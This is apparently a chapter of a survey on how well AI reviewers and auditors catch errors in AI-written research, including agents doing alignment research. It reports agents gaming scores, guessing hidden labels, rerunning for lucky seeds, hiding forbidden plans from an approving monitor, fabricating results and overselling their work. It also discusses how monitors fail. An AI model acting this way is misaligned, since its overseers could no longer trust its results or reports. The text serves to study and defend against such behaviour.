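The Agents4Science conference provides a less artificial test than the cases Luo and colleagues built for their study, because its AI reviewers assessed real submissions. Chen and colleagues took the 38 submissions in which their tool had found fabrications, which contained 1,027 fabricated claims in total. For each claim, a language model judged whether the paper's AI reviews had raised any concern about it.

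The reviews missed more than 85% of the 1,027 fabricated claims. They did best on fabricated data, where they questioned 51.9% of the claims, and they caught 32.5% of the fabricated results. They caught 10.2% of the experiment fabrications, in which the code does something different from what the paper describes, and 883 of the fabricated claims were of this type. Even among the papers with code that the conference accepted, 59.3% contained at least one fabrication.

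Of the 49 reviews that did catch something, Chen and colleagues found that 31 cited a contradiction within the paper. Only two mentioned a mismatch between the paper and its code. The others objected to implausible numbers or a lack of quantitative support. So the reviewers were mostly comparing the text with itself, which works when the author is careless. It doesn't catch something like the hardcoded 85.5% success rate in the BiCA paper, because a manuscript can repeat an invented number consistently. Better writing models will presumably leave fewer contradictions, in which case this sort of review will catch less over time.

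The 85% figure probably makes the reviewers look slightly worse than they were. One script with a made-up value can produce a table of fabricated claims, and a reviewer who saw the general problem might not have mentioned each number. The 49 reviews suggest that AI reviewers fairly often noticed something wrong but missed most of what was wrong.

Reviewers who notice a problem don't always reject the paper, though. Liu and colleagues discuss a study called BadScientist, in which agents wrote papers without running any experiments. AI review systems accepted up to 82% of them. Some reviewers raised concerns about integrity but still gave scores high enough for acceptance.

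The benchmark's tool probably also missed many fabrications. Human experts confirmed 98.6% of its flags, but a tool that flagged one obvious fabrication per paper and overlooked twenty others could have the same precision. To know how far to trust a clean report, an auditor would need the tool's true positive rate, which Chen and colleagues did not measure because searching papers exhaustively by hand takes too much labour.

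The repeat run with Codex puts a rough upper limit on the share of fabrications Claude Code found. The limit is 142 ÷ 270, or 53%, if both agents divided the papers into claims in the same way, which is doubtful. Chen and colleagues chose Claude Code for the full audit anyway, because only 80.1% of Codex's flags held up. That choice is sensible for anyone about to accuse an author of fabrication, but someone deciding whether to rely on a result might well prefer to accept the false alarms.

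### Reviewers that open the files

In *FactReview*, Yue, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) built a reviewing tool that also examines a paper's code. It splits the paper into individual claims and, depending on the claim, searches the literature, reworks a derivation, compares the code with the text or examines the design of the experiment. It runs the code only when nothing else can settle a claim. It may repair a broken file path or install a missing package, but it may not change the experiment, and a result counts only if the dataset, metric and model all match those in the claim. The tool then labels each claim supported, flawed, questioned or unverified.

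One paper under review described a system that generates 3D city scenes from text, and it had problems at three depths. The paper credited image quality mostly to one component, but its own results contradicted this. Removing that component worsened the error score by 4.49 points, while removing a different one worsened it by 15.38. A careful reader could have caught that from the manuscript.

The paper also claimed that users could control the scene with written instructions, but the code chose its rendering prompts from a predefined set. When the tool ran the same scene with the instructions "university campus" and "industrial district", the program passed identical descriptions to the renderer. A simpler AI reviewer, which had seen the paper and the code's documentation but had not run anything, had marked the claim as supported. Two reruns of the main evaluation gave error scores of about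 392 and 390, while the paper reported 369, and nothing in the evaluation settings explained the gap.

To see whether the tool helps people, Yue and colleagues had ten master's and PhD students with reviewing experience review 36 papers under three conditions. Three different students reviewed each paper, one per condition.

| Condition | Issues found per paper | Minutes per paper |
|---|---|---|
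| No assistance | 5.6 | 95.6 |
| With a report from Codex | 7.1 | 33.7 |
| With a report from FactReview | 9.4 | 24.8 |

These differences are large, but the comparison favours the tool in two ways. The measured time included only the students' work, since the reports were ready before they started. Students also got no credit for real problems outside a reference list, which annotators had built partly from claims that FactReview's own software extracted. The comparison with Codex is more informative than the one with unaided students, and the tool's advantage is smaller there.

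Running the code was difficult and helped less than checking the experimental design. Only 28 of the 300 papers in the main evaluation had code, and 11 of those were missing data, model weights or other resources. After repairs, at least one experiment ran to completion for 14 papers, but only eight yielded valid evidence about any claim. Yue and colleagues also measured "false support", the share of flawed or questionable claims that the tool wrongly marks as supported. On the papers with code, switching off execution raised false support from 6.5% to 8.0%. Across all 300 papers, switching off the check of experimental design, which is mostly a reading task, raised it from 6.8% to 12.7%.

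Luo and colleagues got near-chance results from papers alone, probably because they were looking for different things than Yue and colleagues. Luo and colleagues chose flaws in how a system ran and selected its experiments, which often leave no trace in the text. Yue and colleagues counted every sort of problem, including unfair comparisons, overstated novelty and conclusions that a paper's own tables contradict. A patient reader can find many of these without the logs.

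### How AI reviewers compare with human experts

Expert peer reviewers are a tougher standard of comparison than students. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compares the official peer reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals with reviews of the same manuscripts by three AI agents, built on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours judging whether each of 2,960 criticisms was correct, significant and backed up by the reviewer. They did not treat either the human or the AI reviews as the reference.

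GPT-5.2 had 60.0% of its criticisms meet all three criteria, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer of each paper. The other two agents were roughly level with the best human. But all three agents were wrong more often than the best human reviewer. The experts judged 92.3% of that reviewer's points correct, compared with between 81.9% and 86.2% of the agents' points. The agents made up for this by raising more significant issues.

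Part of the AI reviewers' advantage comes from doing work that busy people skip. About three quarters of the papers came with source code, and Kim and colleagues say human reviewers often skip code inspection for lack of time. On one chemistry paper, a human reviewer asked for a comparison with an established simulation method, while an AI reviewer read the source code and found that a central calculation had no safeguard against a well-known numerical problem. The AI reviewer reproduced the calculation on a matrix with that problem, and the program crashed. AI reviewers can therefore check code, although the ones at Agents4Science seldom did.

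About a quarter of the AI criticisms were ones no human had raised, and experts judged 82% of those correct. Even combined, the three AI reviewers missed 41% of the human criticisms that had passed on all three counts. Nobody has a complete list of the errors in these papers, so the study can't measure either group's true positive rate.

AI reviewers also tend to find the same things. When Kim and colleagues compared criticisms from two different AI reviewers, 21% of the pairs made the same point about the same part of the paper, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. This limits what an auditor can gain by running several AI checks. Two flags that each multiply the odds by 2.6 would together multiply them by almost 7 only if the checks made their mistakes independently, and models that notice the same problems probably overlook the same ones too.

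Kim and colleagues found that AI reviewers lose track of material spread across long papers and many supplementary files. This was one of the reviewers' most common weaknesses, and it is a particular problem for artifact audits because the full record of an AI scientist's work can be much longer than a journal article with its supplement. Newer models have since replaced all three reviewers tested and may cope better.

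### What the full record leaves out

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss flaws that never show up in the logs. Some decisions leave no trace because the system made them before it started recording or didn't write down a reason. For example, an agent might see test scores in an early session, decide which approach works, and start a new session with it. The second session's log would contain no misuse of the test data.

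Whole runs can be left out in the same way. Suppose someone launches an AI scientist 20 times on the same question and submits the best paper. Each run has a complete and accurate log, but the auditor receives only one of them and can't tell from it that the other 19 runs happened. This is post-hoc selection again, this time by a person. To detect it, the auditor would need a list of every launch, preferably from someone other than the person who submitted the paper.

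The logs could also be false. Luo and colleagues changed log files to make their planted leaks look consistent, and a system with permission to edit its own records could do the same. Their experiment did not test an auditor against an author who is trying to hide something, and they caution that the method may not carry over to such cases. Logs can also mislead when no one has tampered with them. Claude Fable 5 had a program to check that its experiments had finished. The program reported 41 out of 41, and an auditor who accepted that output would have missed the same four experiments that the agent did.

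Finally, an auditor who has every file can still accept a bad inference, such as GPT-6 Astra's claimed finding about blank answers that its own token limit had caused. To catch that mistake, an auditor has to know enough about how language models behave to suspect the limit. The misplaced credit in the city-scene paper was easier to catch because the manuscript already contained the number that refuted the conclusion. Often, settling the question requires an experiment nobody has run. For Astra's pilot, that would have meant repeating the runs with a higher limit to see whether the blanks went away.

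## What happened when AI agents did alignment research?

In 2026, researchers working with Anthropic twice gave AI agents an alignment problem with a numerical score, and both times the agents beat the human baseline. Another team gave agents open research questions with no score, including one about the personalities of language models. Experts rejected both resulting papers.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

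*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) described what nine agents did with the weak-to-strong problem, which Burns and colleagues had posed in 2023. In this problem, a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. The score was again the performance gap recovered (PGR), which runs from 0 (no better than the weak teacher) to 1 (as good as training on correct labels).

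The models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student four billion, small enough that a training run took less than two hours. For a baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, each in its own sandbox but sharing findings and code, and reached a PGR of 0.97. The work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

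The people tuned published methods, while the agents could invent new ones, started from the people's code and worked many more hours. The result is therefore better evidence that inexpensive, persistent search works on this problem than that the agents are better researchers than the people.

In one of the agents' methods, the untrained strong model first chooses the reply it prefers under several phrasings of the question. The method combines these choices with the weak teacher's confidence to estimate how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong. It trains the student on the corrected labels, then uses the student's own predictions to correct them again. This method reached a PGR of 0.78. Wen and colleagues could follow all of the agents' ideas, and understanding and checking them took far less time than coming up with them would have.

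People still had to give the search some direction. They gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. Their final PGR was still almost three times the human baseline, according to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

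### Did the methods work anywhere else?

Some of the 0.97 PGR comes from post-hoc selection, and nobody knows how much. The agents never saw the test labels, but they could send predictions to a server as often as they liked and get a PGR back. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned the test set into a validation set, which researchers use to choose between versions of a method. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at about ten across hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions more carefully.

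As a cleaner test, Wen and colleagues applied two of the methods that the agents had developed on chat data to new datasets, where the task was to judge whether solutions to maths and coding problems were correct. They could adjust settings but not change the methods. According to Anthropic, the best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, which was still double the human baseline. The runner-up scored 0.75 on maths but made performance worse on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's predictions before training, which were much weaker for code than for maths.

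A trial on Anthropic's production systems went less well. Wen and colleagues tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4 and gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect they drew out the model's preferences poorly, since they tried only one simple way of asking for them. That could be right, but so far there is no evidence that any of these methods improves a production model.

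Anthropic's summary calls the method in this trial the agents' most effective, but in the technical write-up it scored 0.78, well short of the best. This mismatch between the summary and the underlying record is small, but people presumably wrote or at least approved the summary.

### Nobody foresaw the shortcuts

The agents also raised their scores in ways that had nothing to do with weak-to-strong supervision. On the maths and coding tasks, they found patterns in the data that gave away the right label, so they didn't need the teacher's labels or the student's knowledge. On coding tasks, they also ran the programs to see whether the code worked. Some trained the same method with many random seeds, kept the luckiest result and built on it. Others used changes in the returned score to work out some of the hidden labels.

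Wen and colleagues had predicted none of this. When they patched the environment, the agents found new shortcuts. Anthropic says the team detected and disqualified the entries that relied on hacks, but entries with undetected hacks could remain.

A standard way to catch a shortcut is an out-of-distribution test, which uses data that differs somewhat from the training data. If a model has only learned a quirk of one dataset, its score should drop, but here it often didn't. On maths and coding, methods that exploited patterns in the data also scored well on the out-of-distribution test. The maths test, for example, used a different set of competition problems, but the most common answer to a problem was presumably still right most of the time, so choosing that answer would still have scored well.

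Wen and colleagues concluded that people should test agents' ideas on entirely new datasets, as they had done themselves. They had developed the methods on chat data because it was harder to game, but they learned which datasets were easy to game only by watching the agents do it.

### Ten alignment failures, with more safeguards

Two members of that team also worked on a much larger trial in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour. These included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), jailbreaks (complying with a harmful request because of how the user presented it) and reward hacking. The agents worked on small models, with two to seven billion parameters.

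For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature and the other agents' results, propose a method, train the model for about half an hour on one GPU and receive a score. For each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (trained model − untrained model) ÷ (perfect score − untrained model)

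The agents saw the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks. A geometric mean multiplies the values before taking a root, so a method that fails to improve even one benchmark scores zero overall.

The safeguards address several of the problems that auditors have found in AI scientists' papers:

- Before training, the agent writes a short paper that describes the method and why it should work. The system freezes this text, so the agent can't rewrite the rationale once the results are in.
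- One AI monitor reads the code and rejects any method that uses benchmark data or copies from a stronger model. Another compares the code with the paper and rejects the method if the two differ in any way that matters. Approval covers only that exact code, and changing a line means applying again.
- The agent hands in a trained model and never sees a test question. The data for a further held-out benchmark sits under a separate user account that the agent has no permission to read, and the agent's instructions don't name that benchmark.

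A mismatch between paper and code was the most common type of fabrication in *FABSCORE*. Here, the monitor would block a method with such a mismatch before it ran. The monitor is itself a Claude model, so this check is only as good as that model's ability to read code, but it is much better than hoping a reviewer will look.

### How far the improvements carried

For all ten failures, the method with the highest score also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. Chen, Wen and Kirchner then used the held-out results to pick one leading method per failure, and found that the improvement held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also ran Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and a judge model rates the worst thing that happens in each conversation. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure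 and conversation length. Nobody had used Petri to choose these methods, so this is probably the best evidence in the study that the improvements are real.

The improvements depended on having several benchmarks. When the agents worked on resistance to prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in a document or tool output) and saw only one benchmark, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on it. On two others it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, so the model got worse on the second. The same thing happened with jailbreaks, where three teams of agents each worked on a different benchmark. Every team improved on its own benchmark, but the average change on the benchmarks it hadn't seen was close to zero.

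Even with several benchmarks, higher scores beyond a certain point were no longer a good sign of a safer model. For deception, Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran the Petri audit on four methods from different places in the ranking. The untrained model scored 7.5, where lower is safer. A method near the bottom of the ranking scored 8.1, one near the middle 5.4 and the winner 5.7. The audit detected no benefit from the extra optimisation between the middle and the top. Prompt injection showed a similar pattern. The audits covered only four methods for each of the two failures, and the small models may not have been capable of improving further. Still, I would learn very little about a model's safety from its rank among the top methods.

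The repairs also seem to have made the models worse at following instructions. To be accepted, a method could not clearly damage the model's general knowledge, maths or ability to follow instructions. But scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, because the check used only 200 prompts and could not detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. But if the training had no effect, ten drops out of ten would be about as likely as ten heads in a row, or one in a thousand. The ten cases share some models and all use the same prompts, so the true odds are less extreme, but the decline still looks real. Chen, Wen and Kirchner wrote in the blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, that the chosen methods preserve general capability. In the paper they changed this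 to "largely preserves" and dropped "reliably" from the title.

Refusing more requests is another easy way for a model to look safe. In two week-long runs on larger models, agents tried to reduce ten failures at once, and a separate check rejected any model that had become more likely to refuse harmless requests. On the smaller of the two models, the best accepted method scored 21.6. The highest score overall was 48.0, but that model failed the refusal check, as did 69 of the 73 rejected submissions. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had expected this and added the check beforehand. Without it, the agents' top result would have looked more than twice as good, but the model would have been less useful.

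### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner also paid 28 people to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. All had worked in AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures.

However, the researchers couldn't test or revise their ideas. A method scored zero if one benchmark didn't improve, but the agents saw which benchmark it was and tried again. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability checks and scored above zero. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck inflates it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner point out both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

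The human and agent ideas were sometimes similar. For deception, the best human proposal and the best agent method both trained the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as it gave without pressure. The agent's method also included a refinement of the kind that repeated testing encourages. It added pairs of examples that were identical except for whether a planted statement was true, so that the model would learn to correct false statements without contradicting true ones.

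In another experiment, 30 new runs started from a human idea and 30 chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. The agents don't seem to need a researcher to tell them where to begin on problems like these, where the literature contains good starting points and results are scored immediately.

### Cheating in 2.4% of runs

After the runs, an AI monitor reviewed the agents' working records, including their written reasoning, for all 1,601 methods. It flagged 39 methods (2.4%), or about four for each alignment failure, and a second model confirmed them. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten cases involved training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight the agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor that approves proposals. Some cases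 fall into more than one group.

Only one of the 39 reached the top three in its ranking, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. None became a method that Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported. The safeguards seem to have worked against this amount of cheating. But the 2.4% includes only cheating that the monitor caught, and without a measured true positive rate, we can't tell how much it missed. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also say that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. An agent that was trying hard would probably reveal less of its plan in its written reasoning.

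### A weaker model trains a stronger one

The most direct test of the delegation plan was a smaller experiment in the same paper. Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve the alignment of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This version had had some initial training that included alignment data, but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training examples but couldn't change the training method.

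In about 60 hours, the AI agent tried more than 50 solutions. The best one used only about 2,400 examples and brought the model to 65% on a Petri audit of the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, after its full alignment training, scored 72%.

This is impressive for so little data, but the two figures are less comparable than they look. The agent optimised against the same kind of audit that produced the 65%, and picked the best of more than 50 attempts. Anthropic's full training presumably had to address many problems that the audit doesn't cover. Chen, Wen and Kirchner themselves say the result doesn't apply to alignment overall.

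They list other limits too. Benchmarks and audits are only proxies for how a model behaves in real use. Nobody tested whether the improvements would last through the extensive further training on other tasks that a production model would normally receive. Some failures also have no benchmark, because they are new or were too minor in earlier models for anyone to measure, and an agent can't work on those.

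### Two open questions and two rejected papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without a score, using what they call a shadow evaluation. They found two teams with unpublished papers under submission to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave each paper's research question to an agent. An author of the original paper then reviewed the agent's work as if for the conference. Because the papers were unpublished, the agent couldn't look up the answer, and the reviewer had spent months on the same question.

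One question came from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and concerned personas, the stable patterns of behaviour that a language model shows. Fine-tuning a model to be more cheerful and subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives a "direction" for cheerfulness. The researchers wanted to know whether such directions could be used to measure, combine and control a model's traits. This matters for safety because a model's persona can affect how readily it cheats on tasks or takes unapproved actions. The other was an ordinary machine learning question about how to detect that a model for tabular data has become less accurate because the incoming data has changed.

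The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of API credit and additional money for GPUs. They did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments, repairing broken GPU environments and producing complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft.

The personas paper scored 2 out of 6 (reject), and the tabular paper scored 1 (strong reject). Both agents started with reasonable ideas, similar to the experts' own early ones, but gave up on them after small, weak tests. The personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. The tabular agent ruled out six approaches in its first 14 hours and then argued that no detector of the kind it was looking for could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, since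 six failed attempts don't show that a seventh would fail.

One finding in the personas paper shows why this matters for alignment. Earlier research had found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more broadly, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The agent trained models on only the style of such answers and found no broad misbehaviour. David Africa, the reviewer, thought this was one of the more significant results, but suspected that the agent failed to produce the bad behaviour largely because its datasets were small and homemade. Style alone might be harmless, or the experiment might have been too weak to show any harm, and a safety team could easily mistake a weak experiment for evidence that style is harmless.

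### The agents had already read the criticism

The agents failed despite being warned. They could send drafts to outside AI reviewing tools and to a separate AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper. That reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the experts. Africa complained that the five personality traits looked hand-picked, as the AI reviewer had. Nguyen objected to drawing a general conclusion from a few failed attempts, and the AI reviewer had already written that six hand-designed statistics couldn't establish that conclusion.

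The agents mostly responded to objections by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues found that neither agent started over with a different approach, although both finished with more than half of their API credit unspent. Serious objections were mixed into long lists of minor ones, and the agents gave both kinds similar weight. One outside tool was more lenient than the rest, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports.

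The resulting papers were honest, but their caveats made them harder to use. Nguyen praised the tabular paper for documenting its limitations, while Africa found the personas paper so heavily hedged that it obscured what the agent had done. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. A helper agent invented or misrepresented a result five times, and the main agent caught it each time. An audit comparing the papers with their code would therefore probably have found little wrong.

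These trials can't show that AI reviewers can be trusted to spot bad research, because both papers were bad. A reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well, as Kirgis and colleagues also point out.

Another reason for caution is that two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and had their own answers to the same questions. In a side comment, Africa noted that the agent's paper missed the point of the human one, which is slightly unfair because the agent was never told the point. Some members of the core team disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. But the complaints about weak data and overreaching conclusions are specific enough for other experts to check, at least for the paper whose materials are public.

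Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tabular project with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software. The agent found a real dataset in which the data had shifted, an improvement on the first attempt, which used mostly artificial shifts. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying out ideas, and had little left to test the one it chose. Its experiments were again too small, and its paper added nothing new. More capable models have come out since, but nobody has yet published the same test on them.

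A paper accepted at Agents4Science in 2025 offers a partial counterexample. Its team gave a group of AI agents four research ideas, and only the one on AI safety led to a finished paper. The agents tested whether inconsistent answers from a model could reveal a jailbreak attempt. The method failed, and when the agents investigated why, they found that well-aligned models refuse in such uniform language that the method mistakes an attack for a harmless request. This negative result is useful because it explains the failure. But the project needed only samples of model output and some statistics, while the three that failed involved complicated training. People also chose the ideas and toned down the agents' claims.

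### What the score was doing

Claude Opus 4.8 ran both the search for fixes to ten alignment failures and the two shadow evaluations, so a difference between models can't explain why the search went so much better. The agents had feedback in both. In the search, each attempt soon got a numerical score, and a bad idea wasted half an hour of training. The system kept the best of about 150 attempts and ignored the rest. In the shadow evaluations, the feedback was a page of criticism, and the agent had to work out whether to add another caveat or run a new experiment.

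The number of attempts could explain some of the gap. Perhaps the best of 150 papers on personas would have been good. But someone would have to pick it out, and there is no evidence yet that an AI reviewer could.

Because they had a score, the agents also didn't have to make most of the difficult judgements. Before the search began, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had decided which behaviours to measure, read samples from each benchmark to check that it measured them, and thought about how a model might look safe without being safe. Wen and colleagues expect this kind of work to become the main bottleneck in alignment research as agents take over the experiments. Of the agents running on Opus 4.8, only those in the shadow evaluations had to choose their own data and measures, and some of the experts' harshest criticism was about those choices.

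## Would the same errors escape oversight of alignment research?

Most of the errors auditors have found in AI scientists' papers would leave the same traces in an alignment project, and the same checks would find them. Code that doesn't match the paper, substituted data, post-hoc selection and leaked test data all tend to show up in the code and logs. A badly chosen metric or a conclusion the results don't support often doesn't show up there, so to catch it someone has to know what the experiment was for and judge whether it answers the question.

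### Six errors in a lie-detection study

Suppose an AI agent trains a probe to detect when a language model is lying. The probe flags 95% of lies and 5% of honest statements, so on a test set with equal numbers of each it is 95% accurate. The agent concludes that developers can rely on the probe to tell whether their next model is honest. The table lists six ways this study could be wrong and how likely each check is to reveal the problem. Nobody has measured these rates on alignment papers, so they are inferred from audits of other machine-learning research.

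| Error | What went wrong | Reading the paper | Reading code and logs | Re-running | Held-out test | Need for expert judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code doesn't match the paper | The paper describes reading the model's activations before it answers, but the code reads them afterwards | Rarely | Often | No | Sometimes | Low |
| Substituted data | The agent couldn't open the transcripts of a model lying during real tasks, so it made up one-line lies | Rarely | Usually | No | Usually | Low |
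| Post-hoc selection | The agent trained 40 probes and reported the one that did best on the test data | Rarely | Usually, if the logs cover every run | Sometimes | Usually | Low |
| Badly chosen metric | Half the test statements are lies, but lies are rare in real use | Sometimes | Sometimes | No | Not if it uses the same metric | High |
| Leakage | Rewordings of the same lie appear in both the training data and the test data | Rarely | Usually | No | Usually, unless the new data has the same flaw | Some |
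| Unsupported conclusion | Nobody knows whether the next model's lies will look the same to the probe | Sometimes | Rarely | No | Rarely | Very high |

An auditor who reads only the paper has poor prospects of finding errors, which is consistent with the near-chance results that Luo and colleagues got without logs. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) also cites a 2025 test in which no model found more than 21.1% of the serious errors in scientific manuscripts. Having the code helps, but in a 2026 test that Dong cites, the best models found only 46.7% of real mismatches between papers and code.

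Some mismatches between a paper and its code are hard to overlook once someone opens the files. *ScientistOne* (2026) audited 75 papers and found one that described several techniques, including a fast substitute for a slow simulator. The code used none of them and called the full simulator at every step. *FARS* (2026) reports that human reviewers caught this kind of mismatch, as well as untraceable numbers, by checking papers against code, logs and raw outputs, and that a text-only review would have missed both.

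Re-running the code would repeat a mistake like reading the activations at the wrong moment, just as it would reproduce BiCA's hardcoded success rate. A rerun helps mainly when the paper reports a better result than the code produces. *Beyond the Text* (2026) treats this problem separately from the errors that an auditor can find by reading. A rerun can also expose a lucky random seed, but only if the auditor uses new seeds.

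Matching the paper's numbers to the logs has a similar weakness. Dong wrote reports on the output of 74 small scientific programs that passed their tests, then made a faulty version of each report. In 49 of the faulty versions, the report, the results file and the run log disagreed. In the other 25, Dong put the same wrong number in all three. An automated check that traced each number to its source flagged all 49 inconsistent reports and none of the 25 consistent ones.

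An AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25, usually by working out the right answer from the code. In one case it calculated 1 where the report gave 1,000. (It also flagged 12 of the 74 correct reports, but in eight of those 12 it had found real mistakes that Dong had not intended.) This worked because the programs were small. No one can work out by hand how accurate a probe will be after training on thousands of examples, so the auditor of an alignment study would have to run the code.

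Real agents rarely make up numbers. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) hand-labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers that agents wrote for *Into the Unknown*. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, metric or run. In the probe study, for example, the 95% might be a genuine result for a different model. Searching the files for the reported number would miss 87% to 95% of such errors, so an auditor has to find out which run produced the number. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a tool for this that is right 92% of the time when it certifies a claim, but it can certify only about a quarter of claims.

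An auditor can use a held-out test without knowing how the agent got its result. If the probe fails on new transcripts, something is wrong. But the test can only expose a shortcut if the shortcut doesn't also work on the new data. In the weak-to-strong trial by Wen and colleagues, agents learned to group coding solutions by which AI model had written them, and then used the group to guess whether a solution was correct. Tricks like this also worked on the out-of-distribution test, presumably because the same models had written those solutions too. A probe could similarly learn the writing style of whoever produced the lies.

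*ScientistOne* reports an even clearer example. One agent's code earned a valid score of 0.697, which the auditors confirmed by rerunning the official evaluation. The code had reordered a table's columns differently for each block of rows, then restored the original names. This passed the evaluator's checks but exploited a gap between what they covered and what the benchmark was supposed to measure.

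A simple program may detect leakage better than an AI reader. Dong also gave an AI auditor tables of scientific data with planted faults, and it missed every fault that required comparing many rows, including the duplicated rows in all 20 tables that had them. A few lines of code can compare each training example with each test example, although rewordings are harder to match than exact copies.

Spotting the metric problem doesn't require hidden files. Suppose that in real use one statement in 1,000 is a lie. Out of 100,000 statements, the probe would catch 95 of the 100 lies, but it would also flag 4,995 honest statements, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real. The reported 95% would still be correct. Readers can see the problem from the paper if they know how developers plan to use the probe, but without that knowledge they could miss it even after studying the code closely. Bowkis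 and colleagues point out that the damage will spread further once agents start to invent metrics as well as optimise them, because all later research that uses a flawed metric inherits the flaw.

The unsupported conclusion is even harder to check. If the probe detects no lies in the next model, the model may be honest, or its lies may be represented differently inside it. An expert could ask for another experiment, such as training the new model to lie and checking whether the probe detects it. But then someone has to judge whether a lie that researchers trained into a model resembles one that it would tell for its own reasons. Each experiment can narrow the question, but the final judgment remains hard to supervise.

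### Why reviewers might miss errors even without sabotage

Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect that reviewers will miss errors even if every agent does its best and none deliberately sabotages the work. The audits support some of these reasons much better than others.

Part of the argument is that developers train agents partly on human approval, which discourages the errors reviewers catch but not the ones they miss. Suppose an agent makes 100 obvious errors, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and 100 subtle ones, which they catch 10% of the time. If training removes each kind in proportion to how often reviewers catch it, 10 obvious errors and 90 subtle ones remain. Reviewers found 100 errors before training and find 18 afterward, so the research looks more than five times better, but the number they miss has fallen only from 100 to 82.

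In this simple version, training does improve the research, but by much less than it seems. Bowkis and colleagues add that continued optimisation could make the remaining errors increasingly hard to spot.

The evidence supports part of this. Reviewers who see only the paper miss most errors. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems that oversell their work and play down problems, mostly on tasks that are harder or that a program can't easily check. Bowkis and colleagues cite OpenAI figures in which GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples on impossible coding tasks.

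However, the audits didn't compare the same model before and after training on human approval, so they can't show that this training caused the errors. Many of the errors were also crude. For example, a comment in one paper's code described its data as synthetic. An agent that had learned to get errors past people who read the code would probably have removed that comment. Perhaps agents have so far learned mostly to please people who read only the summary.

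Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI mistakes to look different from human ones. In their example, an agent saves a test for scheming as scheming_test.py. If the model under test can see the file name, it can tell that it is being tested, so its good behaviour is little evidence that it doesn't scheme. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer might not look for it. Models can also sometimes recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, and they could recognise a test from similar clues that a reviewer would not think to check.

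The audits offer only weak evidence that the same errors would escape oversight of alignment research. Reporting the best of many runs, choosing flattering benchmarks and overreaching in the conclusion are familiar human failings. Typing a success rate into a script and adding random noise is stranger, though a dishonest person might do it. Once someone has noticed the file-name problem, every reviewer can add it to a checklist, so strange errors are probably most dangerous the first time they occur.

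Another premise is that aligning superhuman AI may require arguments that people can't follow, perhaps because they use unfamiliar concepts. This is still conjecture. In Wen and colleagues' study, one of the agents' methods scores each training example by how well its label fits the strong model's internal representations. The researchers describe this method as alien, but they could still understand it. They do expect that hard-to-verify ideas will eventually appear if developers reward agents only for outcomes, and they suggest also training agents to make their work legible.

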